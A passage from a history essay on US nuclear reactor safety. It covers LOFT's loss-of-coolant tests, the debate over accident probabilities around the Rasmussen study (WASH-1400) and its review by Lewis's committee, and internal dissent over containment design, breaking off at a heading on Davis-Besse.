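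The programme did cover pressure vessels, which the AEC had kept out of the hearing. Oak Ridge researchers cut flaws in steel test vessels six inches thick and raised the pressure inside. When the flaw went through less than half the wall, it took nearly three times the design pressure to start a rapid fracture. When it went through almost 90% of the wall, the crack broke through at 2.2 times the design pressure. The researchers also chilled flawed steel cylinders from about 550°F with coolant as cold as −10°F, to see whether emergency cooling water might crack a hot vessel. As they had predicted, the crack grew and then stopped in three tests and did not grow in a fourth. These results support the old view that a burst vessel was very unlikely.

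### LOFT's nuclear tests

LOFT first staged a loss-of-coolant accident with a working nuclear core on 9 December 1978, about seven years behind its 1967 schedule. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) describes this test, L2-2, and a repeat at higher power in May 1979, L2-3.

Both simulated a complete break in one of the four pipes that return water to the reactor vessel. The researchers reduced the flow of emergency water to represent the loss of all the water sent to the broken pipe and the failure of one set of emergency pumps. They left the main pumps running.

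In L2-2 the cladding reached its highest temperature, 960°F, after 5.8 seconds. Two seconds later the whole core had cooled to the temperature of the water around it. The first emergency pumps started injecting water at 12 seconds and the large emergency tanks at 18, so the core had already cooled before any emergency water entered the system. The same thing happened in L2-3.

The cause was a brief surplus of water. When hot water from the core reached the break, the flow out of the vessel fell sharply, but the main pumps kept pushing water in through the unbroken pipes. Between about four and six seconds, more water entered the vessel than left it, and the surplus went down the gap beside the core and up through the fuel.

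The computer program used for the prediction, RELAP4, correctly predicted the first rise in temperature but missed the sudden cooling. The researchers then entered the measured starting conditions, which made no difference. Another heat-transfer formula improved the predicted peak temperature but still gave no early cooling. The program reproduced the cooling in L2-2 only after they changed how it treated flow through the break. When they used this version to predict L2-3 again, it came closer to the measured peak temperature but missed the early cooling. A newer program, TRAC, also missed it until the researchers changed its rule for when water can wet hot metal again.

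The researchers also designed a harsher test, L2-5, which they ran in June 1982. They switched off the main pumps almost at once, disconnected the flywheels that would have kept them turning, and delayed the emergency water. This time there was no early cooling, so cooling the core depended on the emergency system. It quenched the core, and the researchers found no sign of damage. In a comparison of computer programs, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) has put online, the participants calculated the test's heat-up adequately but predicted less well when the cladding would quench.

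| Test | Highest measured cladding temperature | Distance below the 2,200°F limit | Calculated temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2, December 1978 | 960°F (516°C) | 1,240°F | First rise predicted, early cooling missed |
| L2-3, May 1979 | 1,186°F (641°C) | 1,014°F | Early cooling missed, even by the version adjusted to fit L2-2 |
| L2-5, June 1982 | 1,481°F (805°C) | 719°F | Heat-up adequate, time of quenching less so |

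The early cooling was so convenient that people suspected the instruments. The thermometers were attached to the outside of the cladding, where they might act as small cooling fins. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) reports that researchers checked this at other test sites and concluded that the cooling was real, although the thermometers had lowered the early peak temperature somewhat.

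LOFT ended in July 1985 after 44 experiments, the last of which severely damaged the fuel on purpose. According to Modro and colleagues, the cladding stayed well below the licensing limit in the large-break tests, and the emergency cooling worked even when the researchers weakened it. Only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe, compared with about 90% in the semiscale tests of 1970. In one experiment the researchers injected water above the core, as several engineers had wanted in 1971, and found that fairly small amounts could quench the core.

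How far this applies to a commercial plant depends on scale. LOFT's core was tiny, but *Summary of LOCE L2-2/L2-3 analysis and LOFT/zion prototypic study* notes that L2-3 matched a commercial plant's normal pressure, water temperature rise across the core and peak heat output per metre of fuel rod. Leach and Linebarger also calculated that a large plant would probably show the same early cooling, but they used RELAP4, which had just failed to predict that cooling in LOFT. L2-5 is stronger evidence because the core survived without the early cooling.

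### Whether the dissenters were right

The dissenters had claimed that nobody knew how reliable the calculations were and, in some cases, that emergency cooling would fail.

They were right about the calculations. The programs missed the most important event in LOFT's first two nuclear tests, and one program missed it again after researchers corrected that program. Morris Rosen had doubted that anyone could fix the programs within a year. Eighteen years later, Modro and colleagues reported that newer programs calculated the water flows fairly well but still not the cladding temperatures during the blowdown.

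The Union of Concerned Scientists had gone further in 1971, saying that emergency cooling was "likely to fail". This now looks wrong for the kind of accident LOFT simulated, but it is harder to judge for the plants running in 1971, some of which had much weaker emergency cooling than LOFT. Most of the engineers in the AEC's laboratories and on its staff had not made this prediction, so the successful tests do not count against them.

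The vendors and the regulatory staff were right that the systems would work, but partly because the water removed more heat during the blowdown than their programs could predict. In 1973 the commissioners had written that this extra cooling was probable but that nobody could yet calculate it, and they refused to give companies credit for it until someone had an accepted way to do so. The LOFT tests showed that the commissioners were right about both the extra cooling and the difficulty of calculating it.

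### Realistic calculations, with the uncertainty stated

Since the 1970s, the NRC's researchers had been developing two kinds of program, which Bennett and colleagues call "evaluation models" and "best estimate" programs. The first included the cautious assumptions required for licensing, and the second were meant to describe what would really happen. As the test results came in, the gap between the two became harder to justify. A paper in the documents of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, on options for changing Appendix K, described some of the required models as more cautious than the data justified or as "obviously unrealistic".

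One option was to allow realistic programs but lower the 2,200°F and 17% limits to make up for the lost caution. Another was to keep the limits and make each company calculate the uncertainty in its own result. The NRC's 1988 amendment to the rule followed the second option but let companies keep using Appendix K.

In an invented example, a company using Appendix K calculates 2,150°F and passes, but nobody knows the real margin. Under the amendment, the company calculates an expected temperature of 1,600°F and shows that errors in the program and its inputs would very probably add no more than 400°F. The total of 2,000°F also passes, and a reviewer can see the margin and dispute the 400°F estimate.

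This was roughly what the ACRS had said was missing in 1972, when the data for such an estimate did not exist. *Compendium of ECCS (Emergency Core Cooling Systems) research* presents the large body of work that the NRC and others had done by the time realistic analysis became possible. The amendment carried one risk, because companies could now combine the unchanged 17% limit with a more accurate equation than Baker–Just.

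### Fuel that stays in the reactor longer

The limits also had a gap that neither side seems to have noticed at the hearing. Hobson had tested new tubing, which contained very little hydrogen.

Around 1980, researchers in Japan and at Argonne heated pressurised cladding tubes until they burst. Steam entered through the opening and stagnated inside, and the metal nearby absorbed hydrogen released as the steam reacted with it, up to about 2,200 parts per million. They found that above roughly 700 parts per million, the cladding was much more brittle, even where it had oxidised by less than 17%. Hache and Chung conclude that the 17% limit does not guarantee ductility in such metal. However, burst tubes that had stayed within both limits still survived a moderate blow, which experts considered a reasonable stand-in for the impacts fuel might receive after an accident.

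Cladding also absorbs hydrogen during normal operation, so fuel that has spent longer in a reactor may be closer to becoming brittle before an accident starts. Foreign tests in the early 1990s showed that such fuel did behave worse. The NRC's *Cladding Embrittlement During Postulated Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2008) reports a long series of experiments at Argonne, done in partnership with several companies and foreign laboratories, and attributes most of the effect to hydrogen. The researchers also found that brittleness depended on how manufacturers had finished the surface of the tubes, but hardly at all on which zirconium alloy they had used. At the time, the rule covered only two of the older alloys, and companies needed exemptions to use newer ones.

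According to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026), the American industry is now seeking permission to raise the heat it gets from each tonne of fuel to about 75 gigawatt-days, and the share of fissile uranium-235 to about 10%. In an accident, pellets used for this long may crumble, slide down into a swollen part of the tube and spill out through a burst. This could happen even in a plant that meets the temperature and oxidation limits.

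Armstrong and colleagues argue that those two limits were only stand-ins for the real aim, a core that water can still cool. The commissioners kept that aim as a separate requirement in 1973, without a numerical limit, and the review describes it as a safeguard against failures that nobody had foreseen. Crumbling fuel is one such failure. The weakness of such a requirement is that companies and regulators still have to agree on how to show that a plant meets it.

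The experiments on long-used fuel may not settle this. Armstrong and colleagues trace them to the Argonne furnace tests, which used a heating rate of 5°C per second. Later programmes in Sweden, in Norway and at Oak Ridge kept that rate, which came from early studies of brittle cladding and does not represent a real loss-of-coolant accident in a power reactor. In LOFT's L2-3 test, for comparison, the cladding heated by around 300°C in about four seconds. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the existing results may not apply to every such accident, and they propose a qualitative way to judge which accidents they do apply to.

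## 1969–1979: disputes over accident probabilities

Preventing a meltdown depended on fast shutdown as well as emergency cooling. When a reactor has an upset, such as a failure of the pumps that feed it water, the control rods have to stop the chain reaction quickly. Engineers call this a scram. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, argued that a failed scram was far more likely than anyone had recognised. By Wellock's account, Epler thought about one scram in a thousand would fail. Since a plant typically had one upset a year, a country with 1,000 reactors could expect about one failed shutdown a year. Epler wrote that the industry had done nothing to cope with a molten core and so had "placed the entire burden of protecting the public on the reactor shutdown system".

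The AEC's regulatory staff also used a figure of one in 1,000. General Electric estimated 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, about one in 400 trillion, and all four vendors said the accident was not credible. Stephen Hanauer, who later led the 1971 task force on emergency cooling, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

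### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that disables all the spare equipment at once. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a reactor has three shutdown devices, any one of which is enough, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

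0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹

Now suppose that 1% of failures come from a cause that disables all three devices. The chance of losing them all is then at least:

0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times higher. Using five devices would lower the first figure to 10⁻¹⁵, close to General Electric's, but would not change the second if the shared cause disabled all five. The answer then depends almost entirely on the 1%, which is much harder to measure than the failure rate of a single device.

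One shared defect had already turned up at the Kahl reactor in West Germany. All the new relays in its shutdown circuit could stick when the current was cut, because their plastic coating had not cured properly. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describe how the NRC's staff later used the incident. It was one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. If operators test the system monthly, such a defect lasts about two weeks before somebody finds it. The chance that the system is out of order when a plant needs it is therefore:

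(1 ÷ 659) × (2 ÷ 52) = about 6 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 17 times lower than Epler's figure and 25 billion times higher than General Electric's. A single incident is weak evidence, but engineers had also found and fixed a similar fault while testing the Monticello plant in Minnesota before it started up. Epler may have been too pessimistic, but his estimate was far closer than General Electric's.

The dispute led the regulatory staff to set an informal limit of one in ten million for any single type of severe accident, a tenth of its goal for all major accidents combined. The question of failed shutdowns remained unsettled for another fifteen years.

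### Fault trees and event trees

The staff needed a way to calculate such probabilities for itself. In 1962 Bell Labs had developed fault trees for the American missile programme. To build one, an analyst starts with a failure and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" if all of them must happen and with "or" if one is enough. An event tree runs forwards from an event such as a broken pipe, and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail.

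Here is an accident sequence with invented numbers:

1. A small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years.
2. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the one valve they share sticks shut. Each pump fails once in 100 demands and the valve once in 1,000, so the chance is (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011.
3. The core melts if the pipe breaks and the cooling fails. This happens 0.001 × 0.0011 times a year, or about once in 900,000 reactor-years.
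4. The containment fails early in one melt out of ten, so a large release happens about once in nine million reactor-years.

The second step is a small fault tree, and the rest is one path through an event tree. The shared valve accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk, so adding a second valve would reduce it much more than adding a third pump. But if 10% of pump failures disabled both pumps, the melting rate would nearly double.

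A real plant has perhaps billions of such paths. Analysts have to choose which to study and can miss an important one. According to Bartel, NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s but began to back away from them, because the numbers were so uncertain, at about the time the nuclear industry was adopting them. Critics of nuclear power used NASA's retreat effectively in their arguments.

### The AEC commissions a study

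Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had asked the AEC for the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused to release it but promised him a new study, which it planned to do with a few employees and about $200,000. The staff was busy with licence applications and made no progress.

Other pressures revived the project. The AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental statements because it judged their probability to be about 10⁻⁸, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted this estimate to rest on more than judgement. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, had also proposed in 1969 that society could decide "How safe is safe enough?" by comparing the risks and benefits of different technologies. By his figures, nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology.

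In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, the MIT engineer whom the AEC wanted to lead the study. Rasmussen warned him that the result would be imprecise. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", but thought they might have to learn by trying.

Thomas Murley, an AEC employee who helped Rasmussen, recorded the hopes and fears of the agency's leaders in a notebook. The general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". Commissioner James Ramey, who remembered the failed attempt of 1965, did not want Rasmussen to estimate consequences until he had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. Ramey also had the staff add a comparison with everyday risks such as driving and flying.

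Rasmussen won the commissioners over in May 1973 with a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million probability of an accident with serious health effects. He had based it on pressure vessel failures, and his team had done little fault-tree work. That September he told the Joint Committee that he expected the study to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. He may have been sincere, but forecasting the result was unwise while critics were questioning the study's independence.

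### What Rasmussen's team found

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Rasmussen was a part-time consultant, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran the project day to day. The team examined two plants in detail, the pressurised-water reactor at Surry in Virginia and the boiling-water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980. Reactors had produced too few failures to supply all the data, so the team borrowed failure rates from other industries and used expert opinion where it had nothing else.

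| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Melted core, per reactor-year | 1 in 17,000 in the 1974 draft, 1 in 20,000 in the final version |
| Yearly chance that a person living near a reactor dies soon after an accident | 1 in 5 billion |
| Yearly chance that such a person is injured | 1 in 75 million |
| Accidents with many early deaths, 100 plants compared with non-nuclear events | About 10,000 times less likely |
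| Accidents with large property damage, on the same basis | About 1,000 times less likely |
| Stated uncertainty in the probabilities | A factor of 5 either way |

The team's estimate of the chance of a meltdown surprised the experts because it was about fifty times higher than the one-in-a-million figure the AEC had used for years. At that rate, 100 plants would have an average of one meltdown every 200 years. Rasmussen and Levine also found, unexpectedly, that small breaks, human error and common-cause failures posed more risk than a complete break in the largest pipe, which experts had argued about since the 1960s.

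The estimates of harm were low because the team expected most melted cores to release too little radioactivity to kill anyone quickly. The executive summary compared these results with the yearly chance of dying in a car accident (one in 4,000), in air travel (one in 100,000) or from lightning (one in two million). But its graphs counted only deaths soon after the accident and left out later cancers. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in a footnote that it left them out because it had no comparable data on long-term harm from other kinds of accident. The summary was also comparing recorded car deaths with calculated deaths from accidents that had never happened.

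The team wrote that it did not judge whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC was less careful in its press release, praising "a soundly based and impressive work" and repeating that nuclear plants were 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to cause fatal accidents.

### Too low by 400, or too high by 12

The AEC had sent the draft out for comment in 1974. Gruss's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* describes a reply from the Union and the Sierra Club, by the physicist Henry Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at an aerospace company. They put the risk of an accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the draft's figure. The Union's chairman said the same techniques had failed to predict accidents in the aerospace industry. A further complaint from the two groups, which held up better than their estimate, was that whenever officials summarised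 the study for the public, its "restrictions, limitations and uncertainties have all dwindled and vanished".

The electricity industry's researchers thought instead that the risk had been overestimated. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the final version's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and at most four times too low, but also that the stated range of error was 13 times too small. Reviewers on both sides could therefore agree that Rasmussen's team had been overconfident, even though they disagreed about the risk by a factor of thousands.

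The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, commented on the draft through its own reactor safety study group. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Atomic Industrial Forum also commented. Reviewers had little time before the final version. The study was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and Lewis and colleagues knew of no reviewer who had found the calculations easy to follow.

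The team's answers to reviewers were uneven. Several reviewers asked it to label the graphs in the summary "early fatalities", but it did not. Others worried that radioactive strontium would reach rivers through the groundwater. The team replied that even in a fairly small river, the concentration would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues repeated the calculation with the study's own figures and got a concentration ten times the limit.

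### Lewis's committee

Representative Morris Udall held hearings on the study in 1977 and asked the NRC to have an independent group write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven people to review the whole study. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group. The other members included Herbert Kouts, who had run the AEC's safety research, Walter Loewenstein of the electricity industry's research institute, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton. The NRC deliberately chose a mix of past critics of the study, defenders, and people who had not been involved. The group took testimony for a year and reported in September 1978.

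Lewis and colleagues strongly endorsed the method. They wrote that fault trees and event trees were just applied logic, so it made no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. The method had also already helped show that a check valve problem was the largest single contributor to the risk of a melted core in pressurised-water reactors, and companies had since dealt with the problem at the affected plants. Lewis and colleagues thought the NRC was too slow to use such findings. The study had identified small breaks, upsets and human error as important, but they thought these still had too little influence on the agency's research and regulation.

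They were scathing about how the team had treated common-cause failures. Their main example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. The team calculated one figure on the assumption that the rods always failed independently and another on the assumption that 1% of failures affected all three, then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together:

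| Assumption | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 10⁻¹² |
| 1% of failures affect all three | 10⁻⁶ |
| Geometric mean, used in the study | 10⁻⁹ |
| Ordinary average of the same two figures | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The two averages differ by a factor of 500, and the team had no good reason to prefer the lower one. The independent figure was also so low that it was uninformative, yet using it lowered the answer a thousandfold. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They would have preferred a plausible upper and lower bound to a single number.

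Another example came from the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a fire in March 1975 damaged many supposedly separate safety systems. The last four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because they ran on compressed air and frequent use had emptied the tank. To estimate how close the plant had come to disaster, Rasmussen's team treated the time of failure as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and got a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of gas has about one chance in seven of going 500 on the next.

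They did not accept that a factor of five covered the uncertainty in the study's probabilities. They said it was too small but could not say what the right factor was. Their reasons included:

- The team had very little data on some failures and sometimes derived a whole probability distribution from a few points.
- It had not carried all the uncertainties through to the final result. The averaging of the control-rod figures, for instance, had hidden a millionfold disagreement.
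- It had applied results from two reactors to 98 others without widening the range. Many boiling-water reactors lacked an automatic pump shutdown that, at Peach Bottom, made a melted core after one kind of failed scram ten times less likely.

Estimates of later cancers had a similar weakness. The team had used only one of the two cancer models in the National Academy of Sciences' 1972 report, the one that adds a fixed risk for each rem of radiation. The other model could make the estimated toll four times higher.

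Some of the errors overstated the risk, so none of this showed that the true risk was higher than the estimate. At Browns Ferry the operators had saved the reactor by improvising, and the main analysis made little allowance for improvisation. The team had also "smoothed" its results by adding to the probability of each size of release 10% of the probabilities of the neighbouring sizes, which raised the estimated risk. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" too, and remarked that people would have been outraged if it had lowered the estimate. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said his group had no reason to think that the risk was either overstated or understated, but was sure that the uncertainty was "greatly understated".

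### The missing section on quality assurance

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) made a more serious charge, which concerned quality assurance, the inspections meant to ensure that companies build and maintain plants as designed. Lewis and colleagues describe two memoranda in which a team member named Gilbert told his superiors that they could either collect only evidence that quality assurance worked or examine the defects inspectors had found. He recommended examining the defects. The team then drafted a long section on quality assurance but left it out of the final study.

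Daniel Ford told Lewis's group that this was deliberate dishonesty. The group found the charge "without merit" because Gilbert had rejected the dishonest option, but it condemned the team for considering that option at all. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report.

His colleagues were probably too generous. The study team said the section had not been relevant to its task. But Gilbert himself told the group that Rasmussen and Levine had been right to omit it because opponents could have misused its facts, which he called "indisputable". Fear of misuse is a poor reason to leave evidence out of a technical study, especially since lapses in quality assurance had made the Browns Ferry fire worse. The omission does not, however, prove that anyone falsified a probability.

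### Whether the list of accidents could be complete

Weinberg had raised the problem of overlooked accidents in 1972. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no analysis could be mathematically complete. They asked instead whether the team could show that its omissions were too small to double the total risk.

The group did not fully agree on how much unidentified accidents might add to the risk estimate. Some members thought they might add a little or multiply it by a small factor, but not by ten. They noted that in the three years since the study, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the risk. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Von Hippel went further, doubting in a footnote that anyone could use the method on something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. The others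 let him repeat this in the summary. Readers could therefore see exactly where the members disagreed, which the ACRS's 1956 letter and the Ergen report had not shown.

The group also doubted the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. For earthquakes, the team had used the same square-root averaging and had forgotten to count how many pairs of safety systems could fail together. David Okrent of the ACRS and a colleague had made different assumptions and found that earthquakes might add considerably to the risk.

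### The NRC's statement of January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. In the same statement it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in its decisions.

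It also told its staff that they could use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but could not base any decision mainly on the study's probabilities. The staff also had to search past licensing decisions for any that had relied on the discredited figures. From then on, anyone who asked for the study would also get the Lewis report and the new statement.

Newspapers reported that the NRC had disowned the study, which was only half right, because the NRC dropped the estimate of total accident probability but kept the method. It could reasonably do so because the method can still rank accidents usefully when the total is wrong. If an analyst makes every failure rate ten times too low, the total will be too low, but accidents with the same number of failures will stay in the same order, and a bad valve will still stand out. The total will also be wrong if the analyst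 has missed an important kind of accident. Rankings can be wrong too, since an analyst who barely considers fires will rank them last.

### Three Mile Island and the record since

Ten weeks later, a small loss of coolant, made worse by human error, melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had named both as major sources of risk, and the study's reputation recovered quickly. Bartel notes that the team had analysed a plant from a different vendor and had not identified a sequence in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. But he credits the study with predicting that the containment would keep the radioactivity in. This is a little generous, since the team expected molten fuel to get through the containment floor eventually, and at Three Mile Island the fuel never left the reactor vessel.

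The accident was surprising given the team's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, but it did not refute that estimate. American reactors of these types had run for several hundred reactor-years. Over 500 reactor-years, for example, the chance of a core melt would be about 2.5% at the estimated rate and about 12% at one in 4,000, the top of the team's stated range.

The later record fits Rasmussen's estimate better. About a hundred American plants have run for some 45 years, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years in total, with one melted core. His estimate implies about a 20% chance of at least one in that time. But a single accident in 4,500 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate between about one in 800 and one in 180,000 reactor-years. The record is therefore consistent with both his estimate and a rate twenty times higher. Plants also changed a great deal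 after 1979, so the record does not measure the risk of the plants he studied.

In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a successor to Rasmussen's study that covered five plants. Its analysts had fifteen more years of data and got similar, though somewhat lower, results. This time the commission ordered a peer review of the 1989 draft because the study's "quality and credibility are of critical importance". *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous Astral Codex Ten essay on Wellock's history of nuclear risk, reports that the rate of smaller failures at plants fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and credits probabilistic risk assessment. The method probably helped, but regulators and companies also changed training, equipment and procedures, so it is hard to say how much.

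Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's committee, gave the most confident answer to the doubts about completeness. He said in a 2015 lecture that Rasmussen's team had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His claim is fair for broad categories such as small breaks or a total loss of power, but harder to accept for particular sequences, given what the operators did at Three Mile Island, or for fires, which the team had thought unimportant.

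The 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, supports both sides. A tsunami cut off the power, and three cores melted. Rasmussen's list included loss of power, but the earthquake that caused the tsunami was larger than experts had thought possible on that fault. An analyst could have identified the right sequence of failures and still given it far too low a probability. Anyone who had treated the three reactors as independent would have repeated the mistake of those who multiplied the failure rates of control rods.

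In 1995 the NRC called for wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in all its regulation, as far as the data and methods allowed. But it told its staff to use the method alongside the older cautious design rules and layers of protection, which can still help in an accident that the assessment left out.

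## 1972–1980s: unheeded warnings, resignations and channels for dissent

Engineers raised most disagreements about reactor safety in memos that only a few colleagues read, and the plants kept running. These disagreements never reached a public hearing or an outside review like Lewis's. Some of the memos became public years later, when critics obtained them or investigators found them after an accident.

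### Hanauer's memo on containments

In September 1972, during the emergency cooling hearing, Stephen Hanauer, technical adviser to the AEC's director of regulation, sent three senior colleagues what he called "an idea to kick around" and copied in six others. In *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, Hanauer (1972) proposed that the AEC discourage a class of containment buildings and, after about two years' notice, refuse new applications that used them.

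An ordinary "dry" containment is big and strong enough to hold all the steam from a broken pipe. In a pressure-suppression containment, the steam passes through a pool of water, in General Electric's designs, or over ice, in Westinghouse's. This condenses the steam, so the building can be smaller and weaker. The design works only if the steam condenses as fast as it escapes and none of it bypasses the water or ice.

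Hanauer doubted that anyone could count on either. The staff had just re-examined General Electric's ten-year-old tests and decided that the company, with the AEC's agreement, had misread them by using data that did not apply to accident conditions. He also worried about the valves between the two halves of the building, because one stuck open would let steam bypass the pool. At the Quad Cities 2 plant in Illinois, five of these valves had recently been found stuck partly open. The plant had extra position indicators because the regulatory staff had worried about the valves, but the indicators had not shown the problem.

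Hydrogen was also a problem, because it can burn in air at about 4%. In a hypothetical accident, an amount of hydrogen that would make up 2% of the atmosphere in a large dry containment would make up about 11% in a building one-sixth the size. For this reason, General Electric's smaller designs had to operate full of inert gas. Its larger ones needed fans and valves to mix the air, and those valves could also let steam bypass the water if they opened at the wrong time.

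He was skeptical of the arguments on the other side. General Electric staff said the pool would cut the radioactive iodine in the steam by a factor of 30,000. He found this "hard to swallow" and wondered why the company did not measure the reduction. He was also not convinced that the smaller buildings saved much money.

Joseph Hendrie, a senior official in the licensing division, answered five days later. Hendrie (1972) found the idea attractive in some ways and praised the "brute simplicity" of dry containments. But everyone in the field had accepted pressure suppression, including the regulatory staff and the ACRS, and he thought that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". He wrote that a reversal would raise doubts about plants already running, might make others under review impossible to license, and would create "more turmoil than I can stand thinking about".

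Hendrie did not dispute any of Hanauer's technical points. Hanauer had tried to limit the turmoil by proposing to exempt existing plants and current applications, but Hendrie was probably right that the exemption would not have held. Once the AEC had called a design unacceptable for new plants, intervenors would have asked at every hearing why the old ones were still running. But this argument is about the consequences of admitting a problem, and it gets stronger with every plant the regulator approves. If it was sound in 1972, the best time to object to the design was before the first few plants were approved, when nobody had the evidence.

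The two memos became public in 1978, when Hendrie was chairman of the NRC. Senator Robert Stafford asked for a hearing on them. It was set for September but was postponed when Hendrie broke his jaw, and the Three Mile Island accident delayed it further. Stafford put his questions in February 1980, more than seven years after Hanauer wrote his memo. That August, Hendrie complained to Senator Gary Hart that the Union of Concerned Scientists had put the worst possible interpretation on his old notes. He wrote that they were often cryptic and that he sometimes attempted "some wry humor" in them. The remark about turmoil may well have been partly a joke, but he gave no other reason for rejecting the idea.

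The NRC's technical reply, *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments*, also dates from 1978. The staff wrote it because members of Congress and the public had started discussing Hanauer's concerns.

Later work supported part of what he had said. In its 1990 risk study of five plants, the NRC found that a core melt was relatively unlikely at Peach Bottom, which has a Mark I, General Electric's oldest type of pressure-suppression containment. But if a large part of the core did melt, it could severely challenge the containment. The NRC's *Containment Performance* lists possible improvements, including better venting, other sources of water and hydrogen control. The containment was also not always filled with inert gas while the reactor was running, because operators could let air in 24 hours before a shutdown and did not have to remove it until 24 hours after starting up again.

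Five of the six reactors at Fukushima had Mark I containments. In 2011 hydrogen from the melted cores leaked out of the containments and exploded in the buildings around them. Hanauer had been right to worry about hydrogen and the containments' small volume. But his main concern was steam bypassing the pool just after a pipe broke, and the cause at Fukushima was a long loss of power. A large dry containment would have given operators more time, though it might also have failed.

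### The resignations of February 1976

On 2 February 1976 three managers in General Electric's nuclear division, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together and told the press that nuclear power was unsafe. A week later Robert Pollard, who had managed the NRC's review of several plants, including the third reactor at Indian Point, announced his resignation.

Bridenbaugh had the most specific complaint. In 1975 General Electric had realised that the Mark I's designers had not accounted for some of the forces in a loss-of-coolant accident. Steam escaping the reactor would drive air down into the pool, and the water would surge up and strike the structure above it. Bridenbaugh was managing the company's work on the problem and thought the plants should not run until the problem was solved. In 1972 Hanauer had questioned how the test data applied to real reactors, but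 he had not mentioned these forces.

The three engineers also made a much broader claim, telling the Joint Committee that so many defects had accumulated that a serious accident was certain and only its time and place were unknown. Nobody could test this because they had set no date. They had also joined the campaign for a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power, which voters rejected that June by about two to one. Industry spokesmen cited their part in the campaign to dismiss them, although Bridenbaugh was right about the pool.

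Pollard said the NRC was licensing plants while putting off safety problems it already knew about, and he considered Indian Point unsafe to run. The NRC replied that it was already working on the problems and that none justified a shutdown. Both accounts could be true, because a regulator can know about a problem for years, list it as under study and keep licensing plants. The ACRS had found this when it tried to keep track of unresolved questions in 1967.

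Unlike Hanauer's memo, the resignations got a hearing within weeks, and they led to some changes. The NRC let the Mark I plants keep running but had their owners analyse the forces and strengthen the containments, work that lasted into the 1980s. Bridenbaugh said in 2011 that the design was still "a little more susceptible" to a loss of containment. In November 1976 the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his staff a list of fifteen disputed technical issues. They added twelve more, and the NRC published its discussion of all 27. Congress then required the agency to draw up a plan for dealing with unresolved safety issues. Hanauer testified in the NRC's *Deposition of Stephen H. Hanauer* (1979) that he was now running that programme, with twenty task groups and more than fifty people.

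Pollard went to work for the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the three engineers became consultants. All four became more useful to critics of nuclear power, but the industry and its regulator had four fewer sceptics on staff.

### Davis-Besse and the memos that followed

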